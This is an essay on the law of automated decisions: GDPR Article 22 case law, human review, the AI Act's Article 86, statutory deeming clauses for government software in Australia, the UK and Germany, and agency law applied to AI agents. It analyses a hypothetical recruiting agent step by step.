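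In one Austrian case, an intermediary applied for an energy contract on a man's behalf in October 2023. Within about a minute he received a welcome email from the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, and then a rejection on credit grounds. The supplier's system had fetched his score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to his complaint, he scored 403. Higher scores mean greater risk, and the system appeared to turn down anyone who scored 400 or more.

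The supplier then referred him to KSV1870 for questions, while KSV1870, in its privacy notice, left the assessment to its business partners. In its announcement *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, noyb, the privacy group that represented him, described the companies as passing responsibility for an individual review back and forth.

In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found that both the supplier and KSV1870 had made an automated decision. The supplier could rely on the contract exception because it received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority calculated that spending half an hour checking each application would take 3,000 hours a month even at the lower figure, which would require about 18 full-time employees. But KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no law that authorised the scoring and no consent from him, so it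 had broken Article 22. The authority barred it from scoring him for automated decisions unless he consents.

So the company that rejected him acted lawfully in doing so, but the company that provided the score did not. This is close to what Boardman and Lölfing feared, although both companies had also broken the rules on information and had to explain themselves. The result may depend partly on which language version of the exception is used. The English text refers to a contract with "a data controller", so one could argue that the supplier's contract also covers the scorer. The German text, which the authority applied, says "dem Verantwortlichen", *the* controller. The Court of Justice has not settled the point.

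In the other well-known enforcement case of that month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000, according to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company had failed to explain why. Because the company made its own refusals, the older and simpler reading of Article 22 would have been enough to cover it, although the blog datenschutz notizen presents the fine as an application of SCHUFA. The regulator reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its process.

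### Proving that a score mattered

The SCHUFA judgment left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone can prove it, as Hoffmann (2023) pointed out within days in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*. National courts have since given conflicting answers.

LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, made things easier for the person affected. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), it presumes that if a company pays for a credit agency's scores, the score drove the company's decision, unless the other side shows otherwise. An appeal court was more cautious in an order published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). It held that courts must examine in every case whether a decision really depended on the score, so Article 22 can't support a general ban on scoring people.

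In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that the mere possibility of a score counting against someone does not trigger the right to an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in 2019, and he asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. A lower court sided with him, reasoning that such ratings are a decisive factor in how customers are treated. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established whether the company made a particular decision about him, or how such a decision affected him.

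That limit is sensible for credit files, which may sit unused for years, but awkward for people who deal with agents. An applicant usually sees only a rejection and can't tell which of the scores, searches and reports behind it made the difference. The Bayreuth presumption seems the better starting point when only the company has the logs.

### What the person can learn

A person subject to an automated decision can ask how the system reached it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone provider refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, cited business secrets and disclosed little about how it worked.

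In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's summary of the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every processing step is enough, because most people could not understand either. It might be enough to tell someone how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal. If a company wants to withhold something, a court or regulator has to weigh the competing interests, according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026).

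An employer with a recruiting agent can hand over the criteria the agent wrote and the score it gave. It could also ask the agent for its reasons, but a language model's explanation of its own output may be plausible but wrong. The employer would learn more by changing the data and running the agent again. If removing a two-year career break from the CV consistently raises an applicant's score, the break probably mattered. The employer would need to repeat the test several times, because the same agent can give different answers to the same input.

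### When a human review is only symbolic

The words "based solely on automated processing" give companies a reason to add a person at the end. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases in which drivers sought information about the algorithms of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the court largely granted the requests.

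Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that employees in Kraków investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that these investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act", and there were no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted after an initial warning and a temporary block. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, while the evidence on the fourth was insufficient. Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency on working conditions, records a follow-up ruling in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply. ADCU, the drivers' union, put the penalty at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

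Mike collects decisions that give some idea of how much human involvement keeps a decision from counting as automated. Portugal's regulator considered software that scored students' likelihood of cheating in exams but left the final decision to professors. It held that this was still automated decision-making, because the university gave the professors no criteria for interpreting the scores and the professors would tend to confirm them. Spain's regulator reached the opposite conclusion about Caixabank, whose employees used customer profiles but exercised their own judgment on credit and prices. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, Mike argues that the company must show that a human intervened in the particular case in a way that could have changed its outcome, and that general monitoring is not enough.

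Human work at the design stage doesn't count either. Foodinho, a food delivery company, argued that its system fell outside Article 22 because employees had set the parameters. The Italian regulator rejected this argument because the system then applied those parameters to riders without a human looking at each case. By the same reasoning, a manager doesn't take part in an agent's decisions merely by writing its instructions.

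The Amsterdam rulings also bear on how small a regulated decision can be. In WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola, the disputed processing included a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of rides. In 2021 the lower court had treated ride allocation as too minor for Article 22, but the appeal court disagreed. Mike proposes separating a missed opportunity, such as a ride given to someone else, from a judgment that lowers a person's standing and affects what the system offers them later. The distinction is useful, but it is closer to the lower court's view of ride allocation than to the appeal court's. In a collective claim against Uber, published on the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak, the claimants now seek a ruling that the company's automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22 itself, not just the duty to explain.

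### The recruiting agent, step by step

The retailer's agent wrote screening criteria, scored 400 CVs, called a background-check agent, rejected 370 people and invited 30, whom the manager then saw.

| Step | Is it a decision under Article 22? | Whose decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | No, since they don't yet concern any particular person | Nobody's |
| Scoring the CVs | Probably as part of the rejection, not on its own | The retailer's |
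| Background check | Yes, if the agent drew strongly on the result | The firm's if it is a controller, otherwise the retailer's |
| Rejecting 370 applicants | Yes | The retailer's |
| Choosing among the 30 | Not if the manager genuinely chooses | The retailer's, made by the manager |

The rejections are the easiest step to classify. No human took part, Recital 71 names this practice, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect for most people. The retailer is responsible for them as the controller.

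Scoring looks like SCHUFA, but the loophole that worried the Court is missing. One agent produced the score and acted on it, for one controller, so the applicants can get both explained by the same company. The vendor that hosts the agent doesn't become a SCHUFA merely by running the software, since a processor acts on the retailer's behalf. This would change if the vendor rated candidates from its own pool of data and sold the ratings to many employers. (In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* raises a related question about screening vendors under discrimination law.)

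The background check is much less certain. If the firm returns a "reliability score" and the agent drops everybody below 60, then on the reasoning in the KSV1870 case the firm has made a decision of its own, and it lacks an exception because it has no contract with the applicants. If the firm only confirms that a degree is genuine, SCHUFA may not apply, because that case concerned a probability and the firm has reported a fact. Between these cases are reports that the agent weighed along with a dozen other things. Nobody may be able to tell how much such a report counted, least of all the firm, which never sees the outcome. The firm might learn that it had been making decisions only when a rejected applicant complained.

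An agent can also exclude people without evaluating them. If it reads CVs in the order they arrived, finds 30 strong candidates among the first 220 and stops, it rejects the other 180 people without scoring them. The effect on each of them is the same as if it had scored them badly, though some might call this a failure to select them rather than a decision about them. The definition of profiling may not fit, but the wording "including profiling" in Article 22 means that profiling isn't essential.

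The manager's review of the 30 doesn't make the rejection of the other 370 a human decision. Whether a human decided among the 30 depends on what the manager does. If he reads the applications, interviews people and sometimes prefers a candidate whom the agent ranked low, then a human decided. If he always hires the top-ranked candidate, the agent's ranking starts to resemble SCHUFA's score, and the 29 who miss out could argue that the ranking was the decision.

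Suppose instead that the agent had sent him all 370 rejections for approval, with a one-line reason for each, and he had spent ten minutes on them, about 1.6 seconds per person, before clicking "confirm". After the Uber ruling, the retailer would be very unlikely to succeed in arguing that this was human involvement.

Being subject to Article 22 doesn't make the rejections illegal, but the retailer needs an exception. Consent is doubtful, because an applicant who fears losing the chance of a job can hardly refuse. The contract exception is more plausible. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a post may need a machine to produce a shortlist. The retailer had 400. Reading them would take 200 hours, or one working week for five people, at the half hour per case that the Austrian authority assumed,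 and a first look at a CV usually takes far less. The retailer also chose the Friday deadline itself. Its case for necessity looks weak, although no court appears to have said how many applications would make automation necessary.

Even with an exception, the retailer would have to give each rejected applicant a way to reach a human who can reopen the case. If the retailer has interviewed the other 30 and hired one of them by then, reopening the case may be too late to change the outcome.

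### Other thresholds for human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test the Amsterdam court had to infer from the word "solely". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. More importantly, the Act generally allows solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they use sensitive data. A British retailer would therefore not have to prove necessity, but would still have to give the 370 applicants information, a chance to respond and, on request, human intervention.

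California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, the human must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager who clicked "confirm" would fail the second requirement. This is the most practical of the tests because a company can check in advance whether its reviewers meet it. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

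Colorado's legislature based coverage on the system's influence rather than the absence of a human. Its 2024 AI statute covered systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one, so the recruiting agent would have been covered even with a conscientious manager involved. Legislators delayed the statute's start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law covering technology that materially influences such decisions. The new law is due to apply from January 2027.

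The Colorado approach avoids disputes about whether a reviewer actually considered the decision, but it also covers a lot of software that leaves people in charge. SCHUFA is between the two approaches because the Court kept the word "solely" but applied it to the score, so later human involvement made no difference if the score largely determined the outcome.

### Article 86 and a decision "taken by the deployer"

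Article 86 of the AI Act creates its own right to an explanation. It applies when a decision "taken by the deployer" on the basis of a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment, but only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it.

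Read literally, Article 86 describes two events. A system produces an output, and then a deployer makes a decision based on it. When the recruiting agent sends a rejection by itself, there is no second event. Other wording in the Act gives this reading some support. The duty to inform people in Article 26(11) expressly covers systems that "make decisions" as well as those that assist, and the legislators could have included similar wording in Article 86 but did not.

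The opposite reading is more convincing. A deployer that lets an agent send rejections has chosen to make its decisions that way, and the letters go out in its name. Otherwise a company could remove the right to an explanation by taking the last human out of the process, even though fully automated decisions most need explaining. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and for recruitment none is likely to before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

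The GDPR makes the gap smaller than it looks. If no human takes part, Article 22 will usually apply, as will the right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Article 86 matters more when a human does take part and Article 22 does not apply. Mike reports Sarra's worry about how this affects the people concerned. The AI Act requires competent humans to oversee high-risk systems, but real human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22. The person then loses the right to contest the decision before a human and keeps only the narrower right to have it explained. That is defensible if the reviewer gave the case proper attention, but it serves the person poorly if the reviewer did only enough to take the decision out of Article 22.

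The background-check firm may have made a decision in the SCHUFA sense, but if its agent isn't itself a high-risk system, an applicant can use Article 86 only against the retailer. The retailer must then explain a decision without necessarily knowing how the firm reached its result. The Court resolved the same problem for credit scores.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of when a controller may make them, and the three exceptions would stay. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026, so the current text still applies.

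The Commission's draft does not change the words "decision" and "solely", so it would not affect SCHUFA or settle which of an agent's steps counts as the decision. Its main effect would be to let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The retailer would still have to explain why it needed to make the selection, but no longer why nobody could read 400 CVs.

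## Who is the "decision-maker" when a statute gives the power to an official?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, it matters whether any human took a meaningful part in a decision. The law that governs public officials requires the decision to come from a human with the authority to make it. A retailer can use any person or machine to reject an applicant as long as it breaks no rule, but an official has only the powers that the law provides. If a statute provides that "the Commissioner may" reduce a tax charge, a reduction by someone without the Commissioner's authority normally has no legal effect, even if it was sensible.

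When a statute gives a power to an official, often only the holder of a single office meets the status condition for a decision-maker. The statute usually states the function condition with a verb such as "decide" or "determine", or by requiring that the official "is satisfied" of something, which sounds like a state of mind. An AI agent fails the status condition, but courts and legislatures disagree about when its output can still count as the official's decision.

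People who want to challenge the state also usually need a decision to challenge. In judicial review, a court checks whether an official acted lawfully, and Australia's main statute on the subject applies to "decisions". Australian courts generally expect these to be final or operative, and exclude conclusions that an official reaches along the way. (SCHUFA went nearly the opposite way by treating an intermediate score as a decision.)

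### Delegates and officials who act in a minister's name

A minister with power over every visa in the country cannot consider each application personally. One solution is delegation, in which the holder of a power formally gives it to someone else. The delegate then normally exercises it in their own name and on their own judgement. A statute must usually permit this, and a delegate cannot pass the power on without permission.

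The other solution comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 English case. The government had requisitioned a food manufacturer's factory during the war, and the company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that an official who acts in a minister's name needs no delegation, because in law the official's decision is the minister's. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform personally and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

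Parliament can exclude this rule by requiring the minister to act in person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order, which the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider personally.

Extending *Carltona* to software would remove most of what made the fiction acceptable, because the case concerned officials, who can refuse an unlawful instruction, explain themselves to a court and lose their jobs. The argument for extending it is that ministers are as busy as ever and could answer to Parliament for a program as they do for a department. Lord Greene said that a minister who gave important work to an official too junior to do it competently would have to answer for that choice, and the same could apply to a minister who chose a bad program. Legislatures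 have generally not relied on this extension.

### The letter that nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest.

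The Commissioner of Taxation had the power to waive it and had delegated that power to the Deputy Commissioner. A further authorisation let Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, use the power in the Deputy Commissioner's name, so there were already two steps between the Commissioner and the officer before any computer was involved.

Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December and understood the call differently. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

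Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a system elsewhere printed and posted the letter, which he never read. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Celantano could not explain in court how that sentence got there.

Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on the due date. In May 2015 the tax office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. It later told him that it had issued the December letter in error. In 2016, after another application, it waived part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the 2016 decision was invalid because the December letter had already settled the matter.

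### A mental process and an outward sign

All three judges thought the letter, on its natural reading, accepted the lump sum as full payment, but Pintarich still lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required an authorised person to go through "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and something outward to express the result. The letter met the second requirement, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. Celantano had not considered whether to waive the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000.

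The majority took this test from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed a decision but the registry had not yet sent it out. Nobody in that case doubted that the member had made up their mind, and the only dispute was whether the decision had become final. Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that the test fairly described what decisions generally involve, but did not accept it as a rule for cases in which the thinking itself was in doubt.

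Kerr would have looked at whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard it as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was before him, and sending letters was his job. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter, received a faulty transcript and signed it without checking, nobody would deny that he had made a decision. Kerr also found it artificial to treat the letter's payment arrangement as a decision but not its words about interest.

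The dissent is more convincing, and it need not bind the state to every misprint. Kerr pointed out that Australian law sometimes lets an agency disregard its own decision when a serious enough error makes it legally void. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this. That argument would at least have required the tax office to identify a legal flaw, whereas the majority's approach let it rely on its officer's evidence about what he had been thinking, which a taxpayer is in no position to contradict.

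The ruling left Pintarich with no decision to hold the tax office to. The court itself had raised the possibility that the letter was a binding contract or a promise the office could not fairly go back on, but it refused to let him argue either because the parties might have brought different evidence at trial. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Kerr noted that the bank might have lost out too, since it had relied on a letter that turned out to have no effect when it lent him money.

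The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this because many departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions.

The two-part test could also work against the state. If a letter that no official has read can't waive interest, it is hard to see how such a letter could refuse a pension, and a claimant could argue that the claim is still undecided. The majority accepted that its test might not apply to every issue, such as whether a tribunal has jurisdiction to conduct a review. A court might therefore take the strange position that people can challenge an automated refusal but can't rely on an automated concession.

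### Must the person who decides do the thinking?

In *Morgan v United States* (1936), livestock dealers in Kansas City complained to the US Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum fees without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary could let subordinates take, sift and analyse the evidence, but he then had to consider and appraise it himself.

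A later ruling in the same dispute made it hard to enforce an official's duty to think about the case. In 1941 the Court held that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he reached his conclusion, because courts don't probe the mental processes of officials, just as they don't probe those of judges. American courts now generally require strong signs of bad faith before allowing such questioning, so a person who suspects that an official has not done this thinking can rarely find out. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the official willingly testified that he had not thought about the case.

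An agent that summarises a file for an official does roughly what Hughes allowed subordinates to do. But an official who reads only the summary appraises only what the agent selected, and the agent may have left out a crucial letter. Human subordinates also leave things out, although they usually know which parts of a file their superior would want to see.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian who had been refused a work permit argued that software had made the decision. The immigration department used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that helps officers process applications in bulk. The Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer, not the software, had made the decision. It added that its task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any contribution by AI.

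Under this approach, courts do not have to work out how much of a decision came from a machine. It also assumes that any flaw the software introduced will show up in the reasons. If the software sorted an application into a pile that officers usually refuse, the reasons might look ordinary. The department says that Chinook does not use AI or make decisions, so *Haghshenas* was an easier case than one about an agent would be.

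After a 2015 school reform in Italy, an algorithm assigned thousands of newly hired teachers to provinces. It sent some of them far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, sided with the teachers because nobody could tell how the algorithm had worked. The court allowed automation in principle but held that the authority exercises its discretion in the design of the software, which had to provide a defined answer for every possible case.

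In December 2019 the same court set two minimum guarantees. People must be able to know the method and its criteria, and the decision must be attributable to the body that holds the power, which must be able to check the logic and lawfulness of the results. The court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to non-discretionary decisions. Under this rule, the authority could hardly deny responsibility for a result by arguing that no official had considered it, and it would have to show that its officials were able to check the result.

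### Officials who use generative AI

The first rulings on officials and judges who wrote with generative AI mostly treat the human as the decision-maker and examine how carefully they worked. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment of the company KMG Wires and sent the case back for a fresh one, because the assessing officer had relied on court rulings that did not exist. The judges warned officials with quasi-judicial functions not to rely blindly on AI output. They criticised how the officer had made the decision, but nobody suggested that he had not made one.

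In *Evans v HMRC*, a British tax case of September 2025, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents. He said that he was the decision-maker, that the evaluation was his own and that he was responsible for the text. Colombia's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2024, when it upheld a ruling by a judge who had consulted ChatGPT, on the ground that he had already reached his conclusion and given reasons for it.

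These cases don't cover an official who sends out an AI draft unread. Such an official is in Celantano's position, except that somebody at the tax office had written the template's sentences in advance, whereas a language model may produce a sentence that no human has considered. No appellate court appears to have ruled on this as of early December 2026, but on the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* the draft would not be a decision.

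### Clauses that treat a program's output as an official's decision

Legislatures that wanted computers to decide cases have mostly settled who the decision-maker is by statute, without waiting for the courts. Australia's Migration Act has contained a deeming clause, section 495A, since 2001. It lets the minister arrange for computer programs, "under the Minister's control", to make decisions, and treats the minister as having made any decision that a program makes under such an arrangement. Unlike Florida's law on driverless cars, which treats the machine as the operator and so leaves nobody to penalise, the Australian clause attributes the program's output to a person who already holds the power and can be taken to court.

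Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 works differently. It allows either an officer or a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the Secretary of State's decisions. When a computer does so, the statute treats the computer, rather than the minister, as making the decision, and only requires that an officer is responsible for running it.

Such clauses have become more common in Australia. Huggins cites a count of 29 federal provisions in 2017. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a University of Technology Sydney submission to the Australian Senate, reports 46 by 2024. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials who commission bills, treats express legislative authority as necessary whenever a system makes a decision under a statute. Under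 the note, a natural person, named by position or title, must also have ultimate responsibility for the decision.

A deeming clause would probably not have helped Pintarich. It covers programs that an agency has chosen to use for making decisions, and the tax office had only set up a system for printing letters. Such clauses do little for someone who relied on output that the state regards as a mistake.

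In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority might automate a decision that follows mechanically from someone's age and address, but not one about whether a person is reliable enough to hold a licence. The tax code separately allows fully automated assessments unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. Section 35a is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can depart from it in other laws.

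| Provision | Link between output and official | Discretionary decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Migration Act, s 495A (Australia) | The program's decision counts as the minister's | No express limit |
| Social Security Act 1998, s 2 (UK) | A computer may decide if an officer is responsible for its operation | No express limit |
| Administrative Procedure Act, § 35a (Germany) | The authority issues the act by automatic means, if a legal provision permits | Excluded |
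| Disability insurance amendments of 2026 (Australia) | The program's action counts as the chief executive's | Allowed if a published procedure fixes the outcome |

### Robodebt and the promised reform

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, showed that attribution achieves little by itself. From 2015 it compared what welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If they didn't supply payslips, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights and claimed back the apparent overpayment. This produced false debts for people with irregular work. In 2019 the government accepted in court that it could not establish a debt this way. According to an article by Edward Santow (a former Human Rights Commissioner) and Sarah Sacher, published by UTS (2026), the scheme affected half a million people and eventually cost taxpayers about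 A$2 billion.

Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, which was in force throughout the Robodebt scheme, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own. This settles only whose decision it is, not whether it is lawful. Robodebt's income averaging would have been just as unlawful if the head of the department had worked out every debt by hand.

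In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. The government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. By mid-2026 the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, but there was still no bill.

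On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated decisions in government. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as Australia's first mandatory framework for such decisions. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

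### Discretion as a decision tree

While the general framework was still pending, Parliament passed a far-reaching deeming clause for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians. The clause is in the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), dated 20 August. The government's last amendments to the bill, listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), did not change the rules on automation.

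The clause allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to arrange for computer programs to take administrative action under certain provisions. That action counts "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own. It can include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The legislature has in effect used a legal fiction to supply the mental process that was missing in *Pintarich*.

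The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a much narrower practice than those words suggest. Before a program can make an evaluative decision, the chief executive must publish a standard operating procedure in the form of a decision tree:

1. The procedure lists circumstances that a program can establish objectively.
2. It fixes the outcome for each, so that some circumstances always lead to "yes" and others always to "no".
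3. Any case that doesn't fit goes to a human.

In the memorandum's example, a program could automatically approve a cheap item of equipment that is on an approved list and matches the person's existing plan.

Brennan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the express automation of discretion is unprecedented in Australian law. They argue that discretion exists to deal with unusual cases, which a fixed rule can't do. Public lawyers have long held that an official must not "fetter" a discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that individual circumstances can't change the result. A decision tree applies policy that rigidly in the cases it covers. This is hard to object to when the outcome is always "yes", and their submission would allow automation that clearly benefits the person. An automatic "no" is much harder to defend, because a refused applicant may have had a good reason that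 the tree didn't include.

Brennan and colleagues also criticise how mistakes get corrected. The chief executive can replace a program's decision with a better one but, on their reading of the bill, can't delegate that power. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. If programs handled them all and got one in a thousand wrong, the chief executive would have to correct more than 660 decisions a day personally. The government answers that existing rights of review remain, and that the chief executive may personally review a program's decision despite a rule that normally stops decision-makers from reviewing their own. Without that exception, the chief executive couldn't review the decision, because they are legally treated as having made it.

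None of these safeguards applies to a program that only advises. According to the memorandum, an agency needs no special authority to have a computer recommend an outcome to a human. But a tool can end up performing the function in place of the person who meets the status condition, as happened in Australia's aged care system. iTnews reports that since November 2025 assessors have had to use a tool that classifies people's funding, and that they could not override its result. The Senate has passed a bill to make such tools support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not voted on it at the time of the report.

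### Do these clauses cover an agent that plans its own steps?

An AI agent is a computer program, so the older clauses, read literally, cover it. The drafters in 1998 and 2001 were presumably thinking of software that applied fixed rules, but they did not limit the clauses to such software. Courts often apply general words in old statutes to new technology.

The conditions attached to the clauses are harder to meet. The Migration Act requires the program to be under the minister's "control". An agent can qualify if that means the minister can set limits and switch it off, but an agent that chooses its own steps probably can't if it means the minister must know what the program will do with a given application. A rule-based program satisfied both meanings, so nobody had to choose between them. The British condition is easier to meet because a department can make an officer responsible for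 an agent by assigning the job.

Sub-agents cause a further problem because a deeming clause applies to programs for which the minister or chief executive has made an arrangement. If an agent sends a visa file to an outside service and adopts its answer, the program that in substance made the decision was not part of the arrangement. Human delegates can't pass on their powers without permission, and a court could reasonably hold an agent to the same limit.

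The disability insurance clause deals with agents most clearly, although it doesn't mention them. An agent that weighs a therapist's letter against a family's account and settles on a budget is not following a decision tree, so its conclusion falls outside the clause. But an agent could perhaps read the letter to establish whether a listed circumstance is present, and the published procedure would then determine the result. The test is then whether the circumstance is objective enough for a computer program to discern. Programs can discern much more than they could a few years ago, so the clause's scope may widen without any change in the law.

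Section 35a restricts full automation based on the kind of decision, regardless of the program used. A German authority could use an agent for a decision without discretion if a legal provision allowed full automation, but a simpler program would usually be more reliable. Agents are most useful for open-ended cases, where section 35a rules out full automation. In April 2019, the Italian court required a defined answer for every case, which would also exclude agents from such cases. Its December ruling leaves more room for using an agent, provided the authority can check what it did.

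Suppose that a government agency, not a retailer, had used the recruiting agent, and that a statute gave the agency's head the power to appoint staff. If no deeming clause applied, the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* suggests that nobody would have decided the 370 applications and that the rejection letters would have no legal effect. An applicant might welcome this if the job were still open, but would have no reasons for the rejection and might have nothing to appeal against. Under a clause like section 495A, the agency's head would be treated as having rejected all 370 people and would have to defend in court criteria that no official had ever seen.

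## Who acts when an AI agent deals with others on someone's behalf?

A government department generally needs a statute before a program can decide for one of its officials, but private people and companies need no such permission to act through others. They rely on agency law, the rules under which one person can make contracts and statements that bind another. For example, an employee sent to an auction by a dealer can commit the dealer to a price, and the seller collects from the dealer. Because the software industry calls its products "agents", the same rules can seem to apply to them.

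### In agency law, an agent is a person

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a case-law summary that US courts often follow, describes agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. Both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal duties, above all loyalty.

An AI agent fails this status condition too, and it can't give legal consent. Under a comment in the Restatement, a software program can be neither principal nor agent, and is an instrument of whoever uses it. If it malfunctions, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the fault.

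The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a purchasing clerk may spend up to €5,000 but signs an order for €50,000. The employer can usually refuse to pay, unless it gave the seller reason to believe the clerk had the authority. If the employer doesn't have to pay, the seller can generally sue the clerk for having wrongly implied that authority. When an AI agent places the same order, there is no clerk to sue, so either the user or the seller bears the loss. Treating the agent as an instrument usually puts the loss on the user.

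Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argued that courts should apply agency rules to software, so that the authority a user had given the program would limit what the user owed. But a shop can't see the spending limit a customer typed into an app, and agency law protects a seller who reasonably relies on the appearance of authority. So the user would gain mainly when the order was so odd that the seller should have asked whether it was authorized.

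### Statutes that let software make contracts

American legislation on electronic transactions uses the word "agent" without its usual legal meaning. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. The drafters' comments describe it as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

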